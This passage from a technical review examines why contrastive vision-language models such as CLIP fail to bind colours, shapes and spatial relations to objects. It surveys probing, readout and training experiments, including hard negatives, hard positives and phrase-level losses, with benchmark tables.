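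CLIP's training made more difference in a harder test. Koishigarina and colleagues filled pictures with green spheres and red cubes, added a single red sphere to half of them, and trained a classifier to detect it from the image vector. Accuracy stayed above 80% for scenes of up to 35 objects, while the same classifier on an untrained CLIP stayed at chance. This is good evidence that training added something useful, though not necessarily the binding of color to shape. The classifier could also detect the red sphere if the vector held exact counts of colors and shapes, because the picture would contain one more red object than cubes.

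The image vector holds less information about how features are paired as the number of objects in a scene grows. The CLEVR image probes scored about 90% with two objects and around 60% with many, while the caption probes stayed above 80%. Huang and colleagues measured this loss in bits, using scenes of 18 objects that share six colours and six shapes. Their best probe recovered 42% of the pairing information from the summary vector of DINOv2, an image encoder trained on pictures without captions, while a linear probe recovered less than 1%. A probe that could use the separate features of every image patch recovered 94%.

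DINOv2 never trained on captions, so CLIP's loss cannot explain why pairing information is missing from DINOv2's summary vector. In a similar test with seven colours and seven shapes, CLIP's image encoder held 48% of the pairing information and DINOv2's held 42%. Results on photographs were mixed. Compressing a crowded scene into one vector seems to lose information whether or not the encoder trained on image-caption pairs, which weakens the premise that the training signal is the main cause. Huang and colleagues also warn that a probe can decode information from a vector that the model's own readout may be unable to extract.

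### A matrix between the caption vector and the image vector

If the image and caption vectors both encode the pairing, their cosine similarity may fail to capture it because they encode it differently. Koishigarina and colleagues tested this by comparing the weights of the image probes with those of the caption probes. The cosine similarity between the two sets of weights was 0.20, 0.18 and 0.09 on the three datasets, so the direction that indicates a red cube in an image vector is nearly unrelated to the one that indicates it in a caption vector.

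Their repair is one matrix $A$, which multiplies the caption vector before the comparison:

$$s = \mathbf{v} \cdot A\,\mathbf{t}$$

Here $\mathbf{v}$ is the image vector and $\mathbf{t}$ is the caption vector. $A$ starts as the identity matrix, which leaves CLIP's scores unchanged. Koishigarina and colleagues trained it with CLIP's loss, added swapped captions to each batch and kept both encoders frozen. In the largest model the matrix has 590,000 weights, compared with 428 million for CLIP as a whole. The table shows how often each version chose the true caption over the swapped one on held-out scenes.

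| Test set | CLIP | Matrix, no swaps added | Matrix, swaps added | All of CLIP fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 58% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| PUG:SPAR | 53% | 97% | 97% | 100% |
| PUG:SPARE | 50% | 90% | 94% | 100% |

In these sets, the swapped caption for one scene is the true caption for another, so the matrix cannot do well by scoring natural-sounding captions higher. After training with swaps, the similarity between the image probes and the caption probes rose to between 0.65 and 0.78.

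The matrix did almost as well without added swaps. Even if the contrastive loss barely rewards binding, the small number of possible object pairs in the datasets probably explains this result. CLEVR has only 192 possible pairs of coloured objects, so large batches contain swaps by chance. PUG:SPARE has 3,696, and there the added swaps gained four points. They mattered much more on COCO captions, where a chance swap is very unlikely. The matrix scored 82% on ARO's relations when the training batches included altered captions and 59% when they did not, compared with 63% for the original CLIP. Lo's bound on the reward for binding predicts this pattern.

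The ARO figure should be discounted, because a text-only model can do well on ARO. A matrix could learn to favor natural wording, since CLIP's image vectors all point in broadly the same direction and moving a caption's vector that way raises its score with every photograph. The gain on SugarCrepe's swaps was smaller, from 62% to 74%, about the same as for NegCLIP, a version of CLIP with all its weights fine-tuned.

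The matrix's performance also depends heavily on which combinations appeared in training. Each coloured object in the main CLEVR test had appeared in some training scene, although not with the same partner. Koishigarina and colleagues repeated the test with a split from other researchers that excludes some coloured objects, such as brown cubes, from training entirely. The matrix then scored 1.3%, and a version of CLIP with all its weights fine-tuned scored 0.25%. These low scores suggest that both models systematically chose combinations that had appeared in training.

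A possible explanation comes from Uselis and colleagues, who found that the vector of a two-object scene is roughly the sum of one vector per object. These sums explain about 90% of the variation in caption vectors and 75% to 84% in image vectors on PUG:SPARE. When they subtracted the object vectors, the probes' accuracy on objects fell from 100% to 4% for captions and from 96% to 1% for images, so the probes detect these vectors. A colour vector plus a shape vector explains most of the variation in object vectors, and the remainder encodes which colour goes with which shape. The impossibility argument of Kang and colleagues assumes that there is no such remainder.

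That remainder seems to follow no simple rule. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's scene vectors from the colours and shapes in each scene, then tested them on combinations left out of training. With enough training data, a probe recovered the separate colours and shapes more than 80% of the time, but for CLIP's image encoder it recovered the whole objects at most 20% of the time. CLIP appears to store each combination separately. If so, its two encoders could match on common combinations, such as a red car, but not on rare ones.

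A dual encoder, which encodes its two inputs separately and compares them by cosine similarity, can learn a general rule for binding attributes to objects if its training rewards one. Uselis and colleagues trained small dual encoders from scratch on symbolic descriptions of scenes with up to two objects, using a contrastive loss whose wrong answers included swapped attributes. With 125,000 possible objects, accuracy on unseen objects jumped from below chance to nearly perfect as the share of objects seen in training rose from 30% to 40%. The successful models combined attributes by something close to multiplication, the operation Lo used to show that a single vector can hold the pairing of attributes with objects. Similar models trained on pixels behaved the same way. However, the training batches were full of swaps, and the scenes were far simpler than photographs.

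The matrix helps little beyond the kind of composition it trained on. One trained on attribute swaps left CLIP's score on What'sUp at 31%. Koishigarina and colleagues then trained a matrix on spatial captions from half of What'sUp, and it scored 54% on the other half, so the summary vectors hold some spatial information too. The matrix trained on COCO also lowered ImageNet accuracy from 56% to 46%. In *Where Compositionality Hides*, Anudeep and Poddar (2026) trained a matrix of the same form on ColorSwap, a set of images and captions with exchanged colours, and it raised the Winoground score by at most 0.75 points.

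These results indicate that CLIP fails on two-object scenes mainly because its image and text representations are poorly matched, even though the information survives in each encoder. The training loss could still be the cause of that mismatch. Koishigarina and colleagues suggest that the representations never came to match because CLIP's objective did not reward it.

### Matching phrases to parts of the picture

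Miranda, Salaberria, Agirre and Azkune argue in *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* that much of the failure comes from using the cosine to compare a whole picture with a whole caption. They built BISCOR-CTRL, a test made from CLEVR scenes. Each item has two pictures and two captions that differ only in a swap of colour, size, material or quantity. A model must get all four matches right, as in Winoground's group score, so chance is again 16.7%.

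The diagnostic readout needs no training. It cuts the image into many overlapping crops and splits the caption into phrases, so that "a black cat and a white dog" yields "black cat", "white dog" and the full caption. Each phrase gets the score of its best-matching crop, and the image-caption pair gets the average of these scores. With this readout, CLIP's result rose from 1.4% to 24.9% across the four categories and from 1.5% to 76.5% on colour swaps. The largest SigLIP 2 model reached 96% on colour and 92% on material.

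Miranda and colleagues conclude that the frozen embeddings already contain information that can support binding, but their test does not quite show this, because the encoder processes each crop as a new picture. A crop that contains only the cat has no dog whose colour the encoder could confuse with the cat's. Cropping therefore solves the binding problem, and the encoder only has to recognise the colour of one object, which dual encoders do well. An earlier study of the same idea, *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality*, found that the crops were essential to the gains. The low scores on size and quantity also fit this reading. No model scored above 18% on size or about 20% on quantity, and a crop of one object gives little indication of its relative size or of how many objects there are.

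Their second experiment avoids the problem because it uses features from the whole picture. Miranda and colleagues froze the encoders and trained a small transformer that takes all the image patches and caption tokens together, so that it can learn which patch belongs to which word. For comparison, they gave the same transformer only the two summary vectors, and they also fine-tuned all the weights of the original models while still scoring pairs by cosine similarity. In each case they trained with a contrastive objective on COCO captions, without added hard negatives. They ran the experiment on CLIP and on Perception Encoder, a more recent dual encoder.

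| What they trained | SugarCrepe swaps, CLIP | BISCOR-CTRL, CLIP | BISCOR-CTRL, Perception Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (original model) | 63.3% | 1.4% | 8.5% |
| all weights, cosine kept | 68.9% | 1.4% | 8.3% |
| transformer on summary vectors | 63.5% | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| transformer on patches and tokens | 76.3% | 15.1% | 30.0% |

This is some of the best evidence against blaming the loss alone. All three trained versions used the same data and type of objective, but only the one with access to patches and tokens improved on the unfamiliar scenes. Even so, CLIP's 15.1% is roughly what random scores would achieve, and Perception Encoder still failed on 70% of the items. Training on COCO with generated hard negatives raised the patch-level model's overall SugarCrepe score from 80.9% to 86.3% but lowered its BISCOR-CTRL score to 13.2%. Five models that other researchers had trained for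 fine-grained matching or composition, including NegCLIP, scored between 1.2% and 1.8% on BISCOR-CTRL using their usual cosine similarity.

A readout with access to patches still fails on spatial relations if it ignores order. If it matches "mug" and "plate" to their best patches and adds up the scores, "the mug is left of the plate" and "the plate is left of the mug" receive the same total. Li, Du and colleagues (2026) prove in *Readout Blindness* that direction cancels for any rule that treats the two objects symmetrically, however good the encoder is. Their alternative finds the patches that match each object and scores the relation by the displacement from one group of patches to the other. It needs no training and does much better than the models' usual scores, which stay near chance on most of the tests. They conclude that the frozen encoder retains direction, although this readout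 gets part of the answer from the known position of each patch in the grid.

### Two kinds of error inside Winoground's group score

CLIP's group score on Winoground is below chance, and Anudeep and Poddar separated two errors that contribute to it. CLIP may choose the wrong caption for a photograph. It may also choose the right caption for each photograph but still fail because one photograph scores higher with both captions. This second error comes from content that the captions share, such as a mug and a plate.

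Their diagnostic removes the shared part. If $\mathbf{t}_0$ and $\mathbf{t}_1$ are the two caption vectors, each of length one, their average and half their difference are

$$\mathbf{m} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{t}_0 + \mathbf{t}_1), \qquad \mathbf{d} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{t}_0 - \mathbf{t}_1)$$

These two vectors are perpendicular, because $\mathbf{m} \cdot \mathbf{d}$ equals a quarter of $\|\mathbf{t}_0\|^2 - \|\mathbf{t}_1\|^2$, which is zero. Anudeep and Poddar subtract from each image vector its component along $\mathbf{m}$ and rescale the rest to length one. A photograph's score with $\mathbf{t}_0$ is then a positive multiple of $\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{d}$, and its score with $\mathbf{t}_1$ is the same number with the opposite sign, so the caption with the higher score never changes. If each photograph already scored higher with its own caption, the first now scores above zero with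 $\mathbf{t}_0$ and the second below zero, and the signs are reversed for $\mathbf{t}_1$. Each caption therefore scores higher with its own photograph, and the group score becomes equal to the original text score.

Removing the average of the two candidate captions raised a standard CLIP model's group score from 9% to 31%, and five CLIP and SigLIP models gained between 21 and 27 points. CLIP's low group scores therefore exaggerate its trouble with composition. But the new group score equals CLIP's score for choosing captions, a task where random guessing gives 25%, and the method cannot fix that weakness. It also works only when both candidate captions are available. Removing the average of an unrelated pair of captions lowered the group score to 7%, so the method is of little use for searching a photo collection.

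Anudeep and Poddar also report a result that seems to contradict the linear probes. They joined CLIP's image and caption vectors from SugarCrepe and trained a small neural network to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. It scored about chance, with 50.0% on swapped objects and 51.5% on swapped attributes. They infer that the pooled vectors can't be used to improve the caption choices.

The result is weak evidence that the information is missing. The network had at most 1,000 caption pairs per category, and only 245 for swapped objects, to learn how the two kinds of vector correspond. It scored 58% on replaced objects, where CLIP's ordinary cosine chooses the true caption about 91% of the time. Because the network failed to recover information that the cosine already finds, its scores are little evidence of what else the vectors contain. Koishigarina and colleagues gave their probes a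 much easier task, with one question about one vector and only a few possible objects. Neither experiment establishes how much binding information CLIP's summary vectors hold for ordinary photographs.

Anudeep and Poddar also tested LLaVA-1.5, which uses patch features from a CLIP encoder. It chose captions better than the corresponding CLIP model, with a text score of 46.75% against 28.25%. Its group score was 30%, hardly better than the 28.25% that the same CLIP model reaches after the shared content is removed.

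### CLIP and LLaVA with the same image encoder

Li, Koh and Du (2025), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, compared CLIP with multimodal language models that use CLIP's image encoder and keep it frozen throughout training. They grouped the What'sUp photographs into pairs that differ only in an object's position, such as a dog to the left or right of a table. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model chooses the correct caption for both photographs, and chance is 25%.

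On the left/right pairs of What'sUp's subset A, CLIP's pair accuracy was 1.9% and LLaVA-1.5's was 93.2%. CLIP was right on 49% of the individual photographs, so it almost always chose the same caption for both photographs in a pair. Its summary vector barely encoded the move from left to right. The patch features must have encoded it, because they were LLaVA's only visual input. Weak perception in the image encoder therefore cannot explain CLIP's failure on these pairs.

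The advantage is much smaller on tests of binding. LLaVA-1.5 scored 88.5% on SugarCrepe against CLIP's 80.0%, and 39.8% against 27.8% in pair accuracy on Winoground. The advantage also depends on how testers obtain an answer. Li, Koh and Du normally scored each caption by the probability of a "Yes" answer. When they had the models write an answer, LLaVA-1.5's score rose from 52.9% to 97.1% on front/behind pairs, while the score of a related model built on Llama 3 fell from 64.1% to 20.4% on on/under pairs.

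LLaVA differs from CLIP in its data, its loss, its visual input and its language model, so Li, Koh and Du tried to change these one at a time. The table gives pair accuracy for the main variants.

| Model | Left/right (A) | On/under (A) | Left/right (B) | Front/behind (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.9% | 23.3% | 10.8% | 7.8% |
| CLIP with patch features | 9.7% | 10.7% | 9.8% | 6.9% |
| CLIP with patch features and positions | 22.3% | 13.6% | 20.6% | 12.7% |
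| LLaVA-1.5, reproduced | 68.9% | 52.4% | 78.4% | 72.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, summary vector only | 8.7% | 8.7% | 4.9% | 12.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5, converted to contrastive | 95.1% | 35.9% | 100% | 22.5% |
| the same, without a question | 0.0% | 1.9% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

**Training data.** Li, Koh and Du turned LLaVA-1.5's training data into captions and fine-tuned CLIP on them, with its image encoder frozen. Accuracy on the left/right pairs of subset A stayed at 1.9%, and fell to 1.0% when they added hard negatives that swapped "left" and "right". Unfreezing SigLIP's image encoder did not help either. These results are limited evidence that the data is not the sole explanation, because only about 14,000 of more than a million captions mention left or right, the batches held 512 pairs, and they lacked the computing power to train from scratch.

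**Patch features.** A reproduction of LLaVA, trained by a cheaper method than the original, scored 68.9% with all of CLIP's patch features and 8.7% when retrained with CLIP's summary vector as its only visual input. Both versions used the same instruction-tuning data, loss and language model. Replacing the contrastive loss with instruction tuning therefore does not fix left-right errors if the model still receives one vector for the whole picture. However, contrastive training produced that vector and may be why it is so uninformative about position.

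**Position information.** They also gave CLIP access to its patches, weighting each patch by how well it matched the caption and then adding them up. Adding patches discards their order, so they first marked each patch with its position. Accuracy on left/right pairs rose from 1.9% to 22.3%, still below chance.

**Text encoders.** Replacing CLIP's text encoder with one built from Llama 3 reduced that 22.3% to 10.7%, and using several text vectors instead of one reduced it to zero. These results don't show what a multimodal language model gains from its language pre-training, because these encoders had to compress each caption before comparing it with the image. Compression loses information from spatial words, and *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* reports that a wider text encoder does not reduce this loss.

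Li, Koh and Du converted LLaVA-1.5 into a contrastive model. They used the last layer's output at the final token as the embedding, fine-tuned the model with a contrastive loss on image-text pairs, and scored captions by cosine similarity, as in CLIP. The converted model reached 95.1% and 100% on the two sets of left/right pairs. A model trained with a contrastive loss and scored by cosine similarity can therefore be nearly perfect on a relation that CLIP misses almost completely.

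They conclude that training a model to generate text is not necessary for this ability. The experiment does not establish that, because LLaVA-1.5 had already been instruction-tuned before the conversion. It may have learned to tell left from right then, and contrastive fine-tuning may only have preserved the skill. A fair test would start from a model that had never been trained to generate answers about images.

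The conversion worked only when the model received a question along with the picture, such as whether the dog is to the left or right of the table. With the instruction "Represent the given image" and no question, accuracy fell to between 0% and 2%, although the image encoder and the type of loss were the same. The question lets the model select the relevant patches before it compresses the picture, whereas CLIP must produce one vector that serves every possible caption. The dual encoder's structure is therefore a strong alternative to the loss as an explanation for its spatial failures. Using the question this way would make photo search take much more computation, because a system would have to recompute each picture's vector for every query.

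## Experiments that change how contrastive models are trained

A new readout can show that a frozen encoder still holds some information, but finding out whether the loss led the model to neglect that information requires retraining. If contrastive training favours whatever most easily identifies a caption, adding an even easier clue to the training pairs should make a model learn less about everything else. Researchers have tested this, and have also tried the reverse, changing the wrong captions, the loss or the scoring to better reward binding properties to objects.

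### Easy clues planted in the training data

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, study models trained on images alone, where a true pair is two altered versions of the same picture. They assume that each feature of a picture varies independently and evenly over a continuous range, and that the number of wrong examples grows without limit. They then prove that, for any feature, some encoders that ignore it and some that keep it reach the lowest possible loss. Any one feature is enough to identify the picture, so the others are redundant. This is consistent with Lo's point that an unrestricted scorer must bind correctly at the minimum, because Robinson and colleagues' scorer is limited to cosines. Once the vectors are aligned and spread evenly over the sphere, using another feature cannot lower the loss.

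They then trained 33 encoders with different settings on pictures that vary in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower loss were better at recognising colour but worse at shape and texture. On a second set of pictures, which had handwritten digits laid over photographs of objects, encoders with a lower loss recognised the digits better and the objects worse. Making the wrong examples harder to reject improved shape and texture recognition but worsened colour recognition. A second theorem explains this trade-off by showing that the best encoder ignores any features that the wrong examples share with the true one. This suggests that training only on swaps would reward a vision-language model for pairing colours with objects but not for tracking which objects are present.

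Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, moved the experiment to captioned images. They gave every photograph in COCO and Flickr30k its own number, pasted it across the top as handwritten digits and added the same digits to the end of each caption. One baseball photograph, for example, got 1 0 1 9 9 2. The original picture and words were still there, so the digits would not harm a model that learned everything useful. Bleeker and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on these pairs and trained VSE++, a small dual encoder, from scratch.

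Both models matched the test pairs perfectly when the pairs also included numbers. The table shows how often each model ranked a correct caption first when the pairs had no numbers.

| Training | CLIP, Flickr30k | CLIP, COCO | VSE++, Flickr30k | VSE++, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary pairs | 86.9% | 63.8% | 52.6% | 42.2% |
| pairs with numbers | 57.2% | 13.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| with numbers, plus caption reconstruction | 64.0% | 18.9% | 24.7% | 3.9% |
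| with numbers, plus implicit feature modification | 73.8% | 23.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

VSE++ learned the numbers and almost nothing else. CLIP performed worse than before fine-tuning, so the loss did not keep it from losing abilities it already had. Clutter from the digits does not explain the drop, because when Bleeker and colleagues put numbers only in the pictures or only in the captions, where they could not help with matching, CLIP did not get worse and VSE++ got only slightly worse.

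In another version, they drew the numbers from a smaller range, so that several pairs in a batch could share one. The larger the range, the more the models' scores fell on tests without numbers. This version is the closest to ordinary captions, where the objects mentioned narrow down the candidates but do not always identify the match. The experiment still does not test binding, because the models got worse at recognising a scene at all. It shows that a contrastive loss can suppress useful information when an easier clue is available. It is only an inference that a caption's list of objects suppresses the pairing of colours with objects in the same way.

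Bleeker and colleagues also give a theorem stating that contrastive training with several captions per image never produces an image vector that holds everything the captions describe. If one caption mentions a red car and another mentions the street, a vector fitted to the first loses the street. The proof assumes that training keeps only what the current caption needs, though they acknowledge that no explicit term in the loss forces this. Over a whole run the model trains on all five captions, so the results with planted numbers are better evidence than the theorem.

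The last two rows of the table show attempted repairs. Caption reconstruction trains the caption vector to predict the output of a separate text-only model, which stops the text encoder from keeping only the digits. Implicit feature modification, proposed by Robinson and colleagues, shifts the vectors during training to weaken whatever feature the model currently relies on. Because the vectors have length one, this amounts to subtracting $\varepsilon$ from the cosine of the true pair and adding $\varepsilon$ to the cosine of each wrong pair. At CLIP's highest scaling, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 reduces the true caption's lead over each wrong caption by 10 points, so the model has to find further evidence. Implicit feature modification helped CLIP, which already had other features to use, but did not help VSE++, which had none. (The figures for this method come from separate runs, in which CLIP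 scored 57.9% and 13.9% without the repair.) Neither method restored the scores the models reached on ordinary pairs.

### Swapped captions as wrong answers

The planted numbers make the batch too easy. NegCLIP, the remedy that Yuksekgonul and colleagues proposed along with their diagnosis, makes it harder:

1. A grammar tool swaps two nouns, adjectives, adverbs, verb phrases or noun phrases in each COCO caption. "The horse is eating the grass and the zebra is drinking the water" becomes "The zebra is eating the grass and the horse is drinking the water".
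2. CLIP finds the three most similar photographs for each photograph in the training set. During training, one of the three joins the batch with its own caption and its own swapped caption.
3. Each photograph must then pick its caption out of all the true and swapped captions in the batch. The swapped captions do not count in the loss from caption to image.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned a small CLIP model in this way for five passes through COCO, with 1,024 pairs per batch. They also fine-tuned a control on the same photographs and captions without the added negatives.

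| Test | CLIP | Control | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, relations | 59% | 63% | 81% |
| ARO, attributes | 62% | 65% | 71% |
| word order, COCO (chance 20%) | 46% | 36% | 86% |
| word order, Flickr30k (chance 20%) | 59% | 50% | 91% |
| finding the caption, COCO | 50% | 59% | 56% |
| ImageNet | 75% | 74% | 72% |

In the control, ordinary contrastive training on clean, human-written captions made CLIP better at retrieval but worse at telling a caption from a scrambled version of it. The control and NegCLIP used the same captions and the same form of loss, so the difference in their results must come from the negative examples in the batch.

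NegCLIP's gain on relations is less impressive when broken down by relation. "To the left of" and "to the right of" make up 15,482 of the 23,937 test cases, and NegCLIP scored 50% on both, which is chance level. The overall figure doesn't reflect this because it gives every relation equal weight. NegCLIP's score rose from 47% to 99% on "wearing" and from 57% to 100% on "eating", but fell from 56% to 29% on "behind" and from 64% to 43% on "under". Wording alone settles the "wearing" and "eating" cases, since a person can wear a shirt but a shirt can't wear a person, whereas a sentence about left and right is plausible in either order. This suggests that NegCLIP learned which word order is usual more than it learned to check the photograph. Lo's measurements support this, since NegCLIP's text encoder separates swapped captions only a little more than the original CLIP does.

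The loss in accuracy also looks larger in later measurements. In *No Hard Negatives Required*, Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) tested zero-shot classification, in which a model sorts pictures by comparing them with category names, without further training. On ImageNet, the original CLIP model scored 63.3% and NegCLIP scored 55.7%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported a much higher 75% for the same CLIP model, probably because they trained a classifier on its image vectors. That test would miss damage to the match between pictures and category names, because it measures only what the image vectors contain.

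NegCLIP's gains are smaller on tests built by other rules. Pham and colleagues report that its score rose from 62.7% to 75.3% on SugarCrepe's swaps. The score rose from 45.7% to 53.4% on the swaps in SugarCrepe++, where a second true caption must also outscore the wrong one, and did not improve on that test's replaced words. Winoground's group score rose from 7.5% to 8.0%, a gain of two items out of 400. NegCLIP showed no improvement on the two-picture tests that Miranda and colleagues made from computer-generated scenes.

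### True paraphrases that the models reject

A model trained with swapped captions learns that changing a caption makes it false. In *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (2024), Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues studied captions that are changed but keep their meaning, which they call hard positives. For "the crouched cat and the open door", the hard negative is "the open cat and the crouched door" and the hard positive is "the open door and the crouched cat". In a second set, they replaced one word with a handwritten synonym, as in "fabric on ebony table" for "fabric on black table". The two sets cover 56,191 images.

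A model passes an item if both true captions score higher than the false one. It is "brittle" on an item if the false caption's score falls between those of the two true ones, which means it treats two captions with the same meaning as if they contradicted each other. The table shows the main results, with brittleness measured on the replaced words.

| Model | Replaced words, original caption only | Replaced words, both true captions | Brittleness | Swaps, original caption only | Swaps, both true captions |
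|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6% | 46.8% | 23.2% | 60.5% | 49.6% |
| NegCLIP | 68.6% | 52.1% | 21.5% | 70.9% | 56.7% |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6% | 48.9% | 40.1% | 72.0% | 61.1% |
| CLIP tuned with hard negatives | 73.9% | 55.7% | 21.0% | 74.3% | 60.5% |
| CLIP tuned with hard negatives and hard positives | 69.0% | 58.0% | 16.9% | 73.2% | 61.1% |
| chance | 50.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 50.0% | 33.3% |

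Kamath and colleagues conclude that the field has overstated the gains from hard negatives by as much as 39 points. As with SugarCrepe++, part of every drop in accuracy comes from the harder format. Relative to chance, CLIP and NegCLIP did no worse with three captions than with two, and NegCLIP stayed about 19 points above chance on replaced words. DAC-LLM, a version of CLIP that other researchers fine-tuned on several generated captions per image and on captions with one phrase replaced, clearly did worse. Its lead over chance on replaced words fell from 38 points to 16.

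When words were replaced, DAC-LLM gave the true paraphrase about the same average cosine similarity as the false caption (0.131 against 0.134), and both scored below the original caption (0.160). For a picture of a standing cow, it scored "lying cow" above "upright cow". Its training included no slightly altered captions that remained true, so detecting the alteration was enough to lower the loss. DAC-LLM also scored the original captions much lower than CLIP does (0.160 against 0.234), which would matter to anyone who uses a fixed cosine threshold to filter web data.

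To reduce this brittleness, Kamath and colleagues had Llama 2 write one paraphrase for each of COCO's 591,753 training captions, then fine-tuned CLIP on originals, paraphrases and false captions together. Brittleness on replaced words fell to 16.9%, and accuracy with both true captions rose by 2.3 points over training with hard negatives alone. On swaps, the gain was only 0.6 points. They report that the fine-tuned model kept its overall performance on ImageNet and retrieval. Training with paraphrases but no false captions did worse because the model learned to ignore alterations.

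Training on one kind of caption change mainly helps with that kind. A model trained only on swapped captions and their paraphrases scored 51.6% on replaced words, compared with 58.0% for a model trained on both kinds, and a model trained only on replacements fell behind on swaps. Oversensitivity transferred more easily, since models trained on replaced words also rejected reordered captions that were still true.

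### Choosing which word to change

NegCLIP swaps whichever words its grammar tool finds, and later methods let a language model choose. In *Concrete Jungle*, Im, Madhwal and Gupta (2026) argue that the choice should depend on concreteness, a rating from psychology of how strongly a word refers to something people can perceive. Their pipeline picks a highly concrete word from a COCO caption, has the language model Qwen3 change it, and has an image generator produce a picture that matches the new caption. This gives the original picture a false caption and the original caption a false picture. Changing an abstract word, such as a term for a photograph's style, might produce a picture that looks almost the same as the original, and the pair would teach the model little.

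The experiment fine-tuned the same CLIP model with the ordinary loss on three training sets that differed only in which words were changed to make the negative captions. Changing concrete words gave 81.7% on SugarCrepe, against 78.3% for randomly chosen words and 78.0% for the least concrete ones. On the image-to-text part of SugarCrepe++, the scores were 65.1%, 63.4% and 63.4%, in the same order. An independent model also found the concrete negatives easier to reject, so the benefit came from clearer examples rather than harder ones.

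Im and colleagues also measured how training divides its effort among the wrong captions. With 1,024 pairs in a batch, the ordinary wrong captions together received at least 72% of the total push, although each was easy to reject. A smaller batch gave the hard negative a larger share but lowered the scores on both composition and general vision. They therefore add a margin $m$ to the scaled score of the hard negative inside the loss:

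$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{s_{\text{true}}}}{e^{s_{\text{true}}} + e^{s_{\text{hard}} + m} + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here $s_j$ are the scores of the other wrong captions. In the earlier batch, the true caption scored 10, the swap scored 7 and three unrelated captions scored far lower. Adding a margin of 2 raises the push on the swap from 0.047 to 0.268. Im and colleagues vary $m$ between −2 and 2, so that negatives built on concrete words get the strongest push.

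The margin added little to the final scores. Averaged over SugarCrepe, SugarCrepe++ and Winoground, the model scored 54.2% with the adjustable margin, 54.1% with a fixed margin of 1 and 53.9% with none. The original CLIP scored 47.9% and NegCLIP 53.2%. No version exceeded 8.75% on Winoground's group score, compared with 16.7% for random scoring. Caption retrieval on Flickr30k fell from 48.0% with randomly chosen words to 42.1% with the full method, still above the original CLIP's 37.0%.

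Im and colleagues balance their examples across objects, attributes and relations, but replacing one concrete word with another mainly trains a model to recognize what is present in an image. They do not report results for swaps separately, so the gain on SugarCrepe could come largely from replaced and added objects, which CLIP already handles best.

### Short phrases in place of altered captions

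Pham and colleagues use no false captions. They think a long caption is too easy to match, because the things it mentions are enough to identify its picture. A short phrase such as "a red couch" is harder to match, since another picture in the batch may well contain a couch and something else that is red. Short phrases would therefore make ordinary wrong pictures act as hard negatives.

The C²LIP method starts from Google's SigLIP and trains for five passes over about three million web images with rewritten captions. A grammar tool extracts the noun phrases from each caption. One added loss pulls the image vector towards all the phrases from its own caption and pushes it away from phrases that belong to other images. A second loss uses each phrase to select the matching image patches and compares the phrase with only those patches. Neither addition is used after training, so the finished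 model takes the same amount of compute to run as SigLIP.

The table compares C²LIP with other models that Pham and colleagues tested in the same way. CE-CLIP is another version of CLIP trained on generated false captions. The retrieval column gives Recall@5 on COCO.

| Model | SugarCrepe, swaps | SugarCrepe++, swaps | ImageNet, zero-shot | COCO retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.7% | 45.7% | 63.3% | 65.4% |
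| NegCLIP | 75.3% | 53.4% | 55.7% | 73.9% |
| CE-CLIP | 74.9% | 34.3% | 40.4% | 71.9% |
| DAC-LLM | 74.6% | 32.2% | 51.1% | 59.0% |
| SigLIP | 65.8% | 48.0% | 76.1% | 78.9% |
| SigLIP, same new captions, ordinary loss | 69.7% | 49.8% | 75.9% | 80.3% |
| C²LIP | 73.1% | 55.2% | 73.5% | 82.7% |
| SigLIP 2 | 71.9% | 57.9% | 78.5% | 82.8% |

A single test can be misleading. CE-CLIP and DAC-LLM both gained about 12 points on SugarCrepe's swaps but fell to chance on SugarCrepe++, well below the CLIP model they started from. C²LIP gained on both tests and improved at retrieval. It lost 2.6 points on ImageNet, compared with 7.6 for NegCLIP.

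The row above C²LIP is the fair comparison, because it has the same starting model, images and captions. Compared with that row, the phrase losses added 3.4 points on SugarCrepe's swaps and 5.4 on those of SugarCrepe++. The first added loss raised the SugarCrepe average from 81.7% to 85.3%, and the patch-selecting loss added only another 0.3 points. The gain on swaps was larger for attributes (4.6 points) than for objects (2.0 points), as expected, because the phrases tie a colour to a noun but seldom say how two objects are related.

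Koishigarina and colleagues' probes recovered most of the links between nouns and adjectives from CLIP's image vector on simple scenes. This contradicts Pham and colleagues, who justify their second, patch-selecting loss by claiming that pooling into a single vector destroys those links completely. The small contribution of that loss fits the probe results better than it fits their claim.

The captions themselves also matter. In the control, training SigLIP on richer descriptions with its ordinary loss raised its swap scores by 3.9 points on SugarCrepe and 1.8 on SugarCrepe++. CLIPS, trained on about a billion web images with machine-written captions, had the best swap scores of the larger models that Pham and colleagues tested, at 77.8% and 59.4% on the same two tests. A SigLIP model of similar size scored 72.8% and 55.6%, but the two models differ in data and training recipe, so the gap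 cannot be attributed to the captions alone. Longer captions seem to give a model more relations to learn from, but also more objects by which to recognise the right picture without learning those relations.

### Building the structure into the comparison

Other researchers doubt that changing the training examples will be enough while the match between image and caption depends on a single cosine similarity. In *Object-centric binding in Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining*, Assouel, Astolfi and colleagues (2025) replace the image vector with a set of "slots", vectors that are each meant to represent one object. They turn the caption into a scene graph, which lists the objects, their properties and the relations between them. A binding module then matches the graph to the slots, using the relations as further constraints. They report that the model understands scenes with several objects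 better, without training on specially written false captions.

Pham and colleagues object that Assouel and colleagues' method needs a language model to produce the scene graph, so the language model does most of the binding on the text side before the vision-language model starts. The method also needs a separate pass through the network for each part of the caption, in both training and use. Neither objection shows that the image side fails to bind. More basically, *Lost in the Slots* (2026) notes that earlier work had not established whether existing object-centric methods are enough to fix binding failures in practice.

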